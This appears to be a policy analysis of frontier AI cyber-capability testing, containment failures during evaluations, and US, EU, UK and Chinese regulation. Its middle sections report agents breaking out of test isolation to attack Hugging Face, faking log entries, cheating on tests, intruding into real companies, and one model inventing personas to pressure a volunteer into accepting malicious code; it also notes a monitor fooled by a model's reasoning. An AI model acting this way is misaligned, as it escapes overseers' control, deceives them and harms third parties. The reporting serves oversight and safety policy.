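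Safeguards have a poor record against people who keep trying. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that AISI collected 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models, and that every model failed at least once. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems.

Tests therefore provide much stronger grounds for stopping a release than for approving one. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to learn much from results beyond the specific setting of the test. If skilled testers with good tools and plenty of time fail to get a model to do something dangerous, that is still some evidence that it is safe. A standard that relies on tests should specify how much effort is enough, but none of the proposals in Congress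 does so in any detail.

### How the budget changes the score

Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, so a token limit restricts how much work a model can do. AISI gave models different limits on seven sets of tasks. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the models needed more than 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the cyber tasks, and some tasks took 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could do it.

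A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks, which are the ones most like a serious attack. Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it works. On a set of medical tasks, tokens beyond the standard budget made no difference.

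Testers have a financial reason to set low limits on how many tokens a model can use per attempt. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, an attempt with 10 million tokens costs $50 and one with a billion costs $5,000. A ransomware gang could easily spend $5,000 attacking one hospital, but a tester who gave a model ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would pay $5 million at $5,000 per attempt.

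*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation (2026)* recommends reporting how performance changes with the amount of computing used, as a curve, and describing the test's rules. A standard could then include cost in its threshold, for example by covering any model that can complete The Last Ones for less than $1,000. Such a threshold would be closer to what matters to an attacker than a single score.

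For some recent models, even the curve of performance against computing is hard to draw. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, points out that these models keep improving with more computing per task than they used in training. Their developers can't learn the limit by watching them train. An unchanged model could also score below a threshold in April and exceed it in December, because tokens had become cheaper or somebody had built better tools for it.

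Testers can also overestimate a model that cheats. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models that AISI tested broke the rules of its cyber tests, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models looked up answers online and attacked systems outside the exercise. Asking the models about this behaviour didn't help much, since they described it as wrong less than half the time.

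It isn't obvious how to score a run in which a model finds the answer online or breaks into the computer that runs the test. A strict examiner would give zero for both, although breaking in shows a lot about the model's hacking skill and finding the answer online shows little.

### Thresholds that go out of date

A rule covering every model that can complete The Last Ones would have applied to none of the models AISI had tested by March 2026, and to two by May. If progress continues, it would eventually apply to almost every new model, and testers would have to examine them all or raise the threshold.

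The regulator could instead compare each model with what attackers can already get, as Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks does, but that baseline changes too. If Model K came out in April and open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, Model K would be well ahead of them all at launch, but one would match it by November at the latest. The regulator could then stop covering Model K, even though it would be just as good at attacking email servers as before.

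Tests can also become too easy as models improve. When AISI estimated how long a cyber task models could handle, it limited them to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, the success rates of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would have been too high for AISI to calculate the estimate reliably, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI therefore kept the limit, even though it makes models look weaker than they are.

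In July NIST opened a testing platform that uses data only NIST holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping the data secret stops developers from training models on the answers, but it won't help for long if the tasks are too easy. Experts take months to write harder tasks, and models have recently been improving faster than that. A law that requires a named body to update the tests on a set schedule would probably work better than one that sets a score.

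### The Hugging Face break-in

In early July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools on their own, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had contacted each other through a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Most of the attack happened on 11 July, when they ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers. It faded the next day, largely because many agents' runs ended.

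Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit wasn't exploitable. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers anyway, but they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, and much less to steal answers. In fact, OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

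When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. An agent could help break into a real company and still score zero on ExploitGym, so from the final scores alone, OpenAI would have learned very little about what its models could do.

The agents also faked entries in the records that testers depend on to learn how a model got its result. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the records it examined, where an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. All the examples it saw were small trials, but it couldn't rule out better fakes that it had missed.

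METR's access was limited. It sent two employees and a researcher from Redwood to OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, agreed the seven questions in advance and could remove confidential information from the published version. The investigators couldn't run the unreleased model that was mainly responsible. Their remit didn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

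METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. It admits it knew its handling of the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running all the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data, but it got only some of this access. OpenAI did invite the team back twice after METR pointed out gaps in the data, and without METR's investigation the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

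### Anthropic and the UK institute look at their own tests

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, Anthropic began to search the records of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three intrusions into real organisations, across six runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests.

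Claude Opus 4.7's intrusion had the most serious effects. It reached a real company's database and took login details. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a company's web application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact had noticed anything, and they might never have found out if Anthropic hadn't looked.

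The search missed a fourth case, from January. After discovering it in August, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious.

Anthropic (2026) also changed its explanation. In July it had described the cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After closer study, it decided that the models had ignored good evidence to the contrary and had acted recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of Mythos 5's run and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious.

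The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts more weight on the shared supplier, because the same firm built the tests in all four cases. Both explanations can be true, because a closed connection would have prevented the damage and a more careful model would have stopped sooner.

AISI's accident began in the same week. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

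Unlike the two companies, AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, because a human attacker would have it. Nobody was watching the exercise as it ran, and the activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff then shut everything down within about an hour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that another independent tester disclosed similar cases on the same day as AISI.

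These accidents had different technical causes, so no single repair would prevent them all. OpenAI's agents broke through their isolation, Anthropic's models used a connection left open by mistake, and AISI's had permission to go online. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that under current systems, developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their tests.

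### Safer tests and what they cost

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. It restarted the internal tests after a short pause and the external ones on 31 August. Outside testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards must now keep them on isolated systems with no internet access by default, check those systems before each test and watch the models throughout. Anthropic also built a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the test and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*.

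OpenAI's response was broader. On 18 August it said it had paused training of its next generation of models and was slowing much of its model development while it secured its training and testing systems (Dey, *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, Reuters).

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and spent about two months improving its security with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. Staff must now justify giving a model internet access, and monitoring during each test can flag or block dangerous actions. AISI also changed how it designs tests. It had promised to check that models can solve each task in the intended way, since impossible tasks seem to encourage bad behaviour.

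Anthropic tested its new protections on the three July cases. Its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and Fable 5's ordinary cyber classifiers would have blocked all three. But a different monitor, which checks a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation.

The new controls may also make the tests less informative. AISI allowed internet access to find out what a model could do with an attacker's resources. If it now limits the model to a few approved websites, the model may fail at tasks it could complete for a criminal who gave it unrestricted access. Testers can reduce this problem by copying the tools and pages a model is likely to need onto an isolated network, but they can't copy the whole internet.

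Pauses are another problem. AISI's pause lasted from August until the end of September, and OpenAI released Astra during it. AISI's work hadn't stopped altogether, because it had tested Astra before the release. But it was not until 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch, that AISI published its finding that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A law that requires testing before release also needs a rule for what happens when the tester has to stop work for two months.

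### Who has the staff, computers and access

| Tester | Staff and experience | Computing | Access to models | Classified information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The largest teams; Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and related work in August | Their own | Complete | Only what agencies share |
| CAISI | More than 40 assessments by May 2026 | Little public information | By agreement with developers | Can receive it from other agencies |
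| NSA | Secret | Secret | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Its own intelligence |
| AISI | More than 30 models tested by December 2025 | Has run tests above 100 million tokens | By agreement with developers | Through the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Private evaluators | Small teams: three people investigated the Hugging Face break-in | Often supplied by the developer | Set by contract | Normally none |

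Developers are far ahead of government testers on everything except classified information. In their searches for past accidents, Anthropic scanned 481 million records, while AISI had scanned about 40,000 by early August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). Anthropic had more to search because it runs far more tests, and AISI hadn't finished. Even so, a government tester could hardly repeat a developer's full programme of tests in a month.

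AISI has the longest public record of the government testers, but no British law requires companies to give it their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that AISI has attracted very good people despite paying less than the companies do, but that it depends on the companies' goodwill. That goodwill did not extend to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to approved partners on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold further models from AISI until American officials had examined them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

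CAISI is closer to the developers and to the agencies that make the decisions, but outsiders know less about how it works. When CAISI announced its new testing agreements in May, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear which standards CAISI would apply. The companies have complained that CAISI and AISI use different methods, so a model could do well in one country's tests and badly in the other's. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that in July an international network of government testers, which includes both bodies, completed its first guidance on best practice.

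Private evaluators can be more open than an agency, but their small size is a serious limit. METR investigated OpenAI's accident, has signed an agreement to spend at least eight weeks on Anthropic's, and is discussing a review of AISI's. A mistake in METR's methods could affect the independent account of all three accidents.

Outside evaluators also need a developer's employees to speak freely. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one reported that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to outside assessment, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right. But if employees become afraid to speak,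 an investigator with excellent access to documents could still miss a problem that all the staff know about.

### Problems that a new tester won't solve

Some of these weaknesses would go away if somebody else did the testing. Unlike an agency or a nonprofit, a developer has a commercial reason to interpret an unclear result in its own favour. AISI has trouble getting models for political reasons, and private evaluators lack money and classified information for reasons unrelated to their skill. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to bring in would avoid most of these problems.

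Other weaknesses would remain. No tester can prove that a model lacks an ability, and every tester's hardest tasks eventually become too easy. All testers increasingly rely on AI to read the records, because people can't read them fast enough. METR had to use AI agents that it called "often-unreliable" for much of its analysis. Anthropic's first search, also done by AI, missed the January case. AISI warns that its automated monitor may have missed some of the cheating. Moving the tests from a company to the NSA would change who benefits from a mistake, but the agency would face the same technical problems with less computing power for this work than the developer has.

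So it would make sense to divide the work. The developer could supply the model and the computers, an outside body could choose the tasks and the budget and read the complete records, and the NSA could add tests based on flaws that only it knows about. Each would need to meet the same minimum rules on isolation and live monitoring, and to report accidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI published accounts of their accidents, though none had to publish as much as it did. The NSA tests some of the same models, and the public cannot know whether it has had an accident too.

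## Can national standards work when models cross borders?

Suppose Congress passed an excellent law on cyber-capable models and American testers never made a mistake. Model K's developer, a US company, would have to delay releasing the model until most owners of the email server had installed the fixes. A hospital in Lyon that runs the same server would benefit without paying anything, because criminals everywhere would be unable to use Model K. But the law wouldn't bind a Chinese developer with an equally capable model, and it might stop the hospital from using Model K to check its own systems.

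A government can regulate the companies based in its country or the products sold there. The United States has the most power over AI companies at home, because the strongest models are American. The EU relies on its power over sales, and can fine a developer or shut it out of a market of about 450 million people. But the EU has little power over a developer that never offers its model there, and someone elsewhere can still use that model to attack computer systems in the EU.

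Countries with few AI developers still face AI-assisted attacks. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of such attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He gave no breakdown, and some of the increase may have come from organisations becoming quicker to suspect AI.

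### What EU law requires on cyber risk

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine their developers until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026). The strictest duties apply to models that could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and the Commission can add others. Developers of models in this group must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists "cyber offence" among the risks these developers must address.

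A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused and has to show compliance another way. On cyber risk, the code covers models that would make sophisticated attacks much easier or much larger, for instance by finding flaws and writing exploits automatically.

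Model K fits that description, so its developer would have to define levels of risk in advance, test the model, normally bring in outside evaluators, and decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It would then send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, usually by the day of release. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, so on launch day Europe depends on the developer's judgement almost as much as California does.

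The Commission's powers after launch are much greater than California's. It can demand documents, get access to the model for its own tests and require a developer to reduce a risk, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, 3% is $150 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

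| Decision | EU AI Act | US federal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | The NSA's director decides, using a classified benchmark |
| Who tests | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; the Commission can test too | Government agencies, if the developer agrees |
| Which safeguards are enough | The developer decides, and the Commission can object | No published standard |
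| Who gets access first | No rule | The developer and the government choose partners |
| Who can stop a release | The Commission can restrict or recall a model | The order gives no such power, but Commerce has used export controls |

The EU's approach is much easier for a developer to understand in advance. The American agencies can look at a model earlier, and they know more about foreign hackers. Neither the EU nor the US has a clear rule for when Model K's classifiers are good enough.

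The Commission's first cases are about accidents during testing. In October Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about security, external evaluation and how they monitor their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. Publicly, the Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

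Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these accidents, because it exempts testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* conceded that the rules don't apply during tests, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Act partly supports this view, since its exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But OpenAI never intended to run such a test, so a court could reasonably rule either way.

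The AI Office may also have too few people to investigate companies, which would make even large fines less of a deterrent. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### How allies got access to Mythos

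In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview mostly to American organisations. AISI could test it, but EU bodies had to wait. Anthropic turned down an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because it came at short notice (IAPP). Soon afterwards George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led OpenAI's talks with Brussels, offered the European Commission access to OpenAI's new model. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, warned in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that selective distribution creates a "bottleneck for access to this power".

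In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to the model, but the two sides spent months negotiating the terms. One issue was how much Anthropic could see of EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The June export controls complicated the talks further. In the Financial Times article *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner said the US government had chosen a tool "very poorly suited" to its aim, just when allies were supposed to be using the model for defence.

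ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA could use the model only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and also got GPT-6 Astra. To depend less on such separate deals, the Commission is working with ENISA on a plan for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

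Britain had better access but nearly lost it in September, when Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations and the White House asked for American agencies to see new models before AISI did. A US official said the government wanted to secure American systems first and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

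Such a policy delays repairs in allied countries. If American agencies take 30 days to examine Model K, the hospital in Lyon starts its repairs a month after one in Boston, even though both run the same email server. The United States also loses out, because AISI, which is better funded than CAISI, can't test the model while it is new. CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

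In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again test leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes his caution about how long this would last: "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed". In September Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, had written that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent tests compulsory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. But a British law could only make tests a condition of selling a model in Britain, so it could not force Anthropic to hand over a model that it sells only to Americans.

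In October Conner listed as an open question whether the unpublished US framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's renewed access shows that Washington can allow such sharing, but not whether the framework contains a rule, an exception for close allies, or nothing on the subject. The 28 withheld messages that cleared trusted partners might settle this if any of those partners were foreign.

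### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

All of these arrangements assume that the developer runs the model on its own computers. Suppose Model K's developer instead publishes the weights, a trillion parameters stored at half a byte each. Anyone with a fast connection could then download the 500-gigabyte file in a little over an hour. Running the model takes expensive chips, but an attacker can rent them.

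The attacker can leave out the classifiers and train the model to stop refusing. In 2023 researchers at Palisade Research undid the safety training of one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The developer has no account to close and no records to search. If the government orders the developer to withdraw Model K, the copies in Brazil and Vietnam remain.

A safety standard for open-weight models therefore has to apply entirely before the weights are published. Testers should remove the model's refusals and train it further on hacking, since attackers will do the same. The developer could also run the model as a hosted service for some months, while defenders use it to fix security flaws, and then publish the weights. The EU's rules for the riskiest models apply to open-weight ones, unlike the American framework, which reportedly exempts them. But a fine would do little to deter a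 foreign developer with no sales or staff in Europe.

Open weights also have advantages for defenders abroad. A hospital that runs the model itself doesn't have to send its code to an American company, and the Commerce Department can't cut off its access. War on the Rocks argues that each unpredictable pause in US access pushes companies and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. Many hospitals would accept a lag of four to seven months in exchange for reliable access.

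### China's rules and the dispute over distillation

The James Madison Institute, a critic of American vetting, points out that China's government can veto AI products over the content they show its citizens. But China's 2023 rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. If a Chinese company publishes a strong hacking model abroad, those rules do little to protect a hospital in Lyon.

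Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. It also bars anyone from sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Later that year the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, which had told the software's maintainers about the Log4Shell flaw but had not promptly told the ministry. So if Chinese companies use AI to find thousands of flaws in their products, their government could hear of them before most users do and, like the NSA, would be tempted to keep some secret for its spies to use.

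China favours international cooperation on AI in general, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for it. But Beijing and Washington disagree about how Chinese companies have caught up. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

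Distilling a model, which means training a copy on its answers, can be cheap. A company could open a thousand accounts under different names and ask a thousand questions from each. If each answer runs to 2,000 tokens, at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the million answers cost $50,000, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model costs to develop. The American model's weights never leave its developer's computers. The copy is usually weaker, because the answers contain only part of what the original has learned.

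Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). One US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

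The answer affects how much a restricted release can achieve. Distilling a model requires access to its answers, so limiting Mythos 5 to a few partners makes it hard to distil. But anyone can buy access to Fable 5, which is the same underlying model. Its classifiers should keep most exploits out of a copy's training data, while letting through a lot of ordinary programming. Mythos Preview learned to hack largely by becoming good at programming, so a copy might acquire some of the same skill without being trained on exploits. Nobody has published a measurement of how much hacking skill a copy gains this way.

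### Keeping a restricted model secure

Someone who steals a model's weights can do anything an attacker could do with an open-weight model, and Just Security points out that an adversary could also study the weights to build a competing model. Unauthorised use of an account is less serious because the developer can close the account. An outside tester such as ENISA can work through an account, without a copy of the weights. Sharing a model with allies through accounts adds some risk of misuse but little risk of permanently losing control of the model.

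RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) described 38 ways to steal weights and proposed five levels of security. The third level is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Only the fifth is meant to stop the most capable governments when the theft is a top priority for them, and RAND's researchers thought that no developer could reach it without help from national security agencies. The EU's code requires protection mainly against the thieves covered by the third level, so a developer could comply and still lose its model to a foreign intelligence service.

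One simple protection against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that store a model. If the computers that hold Model K's 500-gigabyte file can send out only one megabit per second, a thief needs about 46 days to copy it, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025. They are less effective against an employee who can change them, or against a model that breaks into its developer's own systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

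In October the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards (eSecurity Planet, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, 2026).

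The intrusion is not evidence that anyone could have taken Mythos 5. If anything, it suggests that Anthropic keeps the model's weights well away from its office software. But customer details can help a criminal pose as an approved user, and the vetting scheme depends on telling criminals from approved users. The break-in also began with a supplier, so a standard that covered only the developer would have missed the weak point.

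### What common rules would bind anyone to do

Burnham wants the G20, whose members include the United States, China and the EU, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit on 27–28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails":

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
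- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

As proposed, the compact would not be legally binding, because G20 agreements are political promises that each government would have to turn into law at home. The four guardrails would not settle much about Model K either, since they contain no threshold for its hacking ability, no standard for its classifiers and no power to stop its release. Only the last guardrail deals directly with criminals, because the compact is mainly about keeping control of AI systems.

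The AI Security Institute is supposed to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and these may be more specific. But in October the institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Britain does plan binding rules for the organisations that attackers target, and a bill before Parliament would make essential services such as hospitals and water companies report serious attacks within 24 hours.

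Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both Washington and Beijing. President Trump has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Under its American presidency, the G20 has already produced the *AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which instead promotes productivity and industrial growth. Britain's fallback is a "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). It could agree on more, but without the United States it would have authority over few of the developers that matter.

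King Charles has launched a separate set of principles with several of the companies, under which developers and users of AI should share responsibility for foreseeable harm, but the principles aren't designed to shape regulation. The UN will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December, ahead of a "global dialogue" in May 2027 (Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*). Neither the principles nor the UN talks create duties for developers. A treaty could do so, and the former British minister Darren Jones has called for one on superintelligence, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. No government has yet published a text showing what such a treaty would require.

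National AI institutes already cooperate in a more modest way, through a network of ten members that includes the United States, Britain and the EU, but not China. According to AISI, the guidance the network completed in July covers how to choose tests, how to get a model's best performance, and which settings and records to keep so that others can compare the results. The guidance is voluntary for institutes, and developers don't have to supply models. But if AISI and CAISI use it to test Model K in the same way, the developer can't pick the result it prefers, and a smaller country can use their findings instead of repeating the work.

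The network's members could go further without waiting for China or a treaty by promising to warn one another within a fixed time when a developer loses its weights or an agent attacks a foreign organisation. Australia learned in September that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare statistics portal in June. The EU's code already gives developers five days to tell the AI Office about a serious security breach such as stolen weights, but this helps a hospital in Sydney only if the office passes the warning on.
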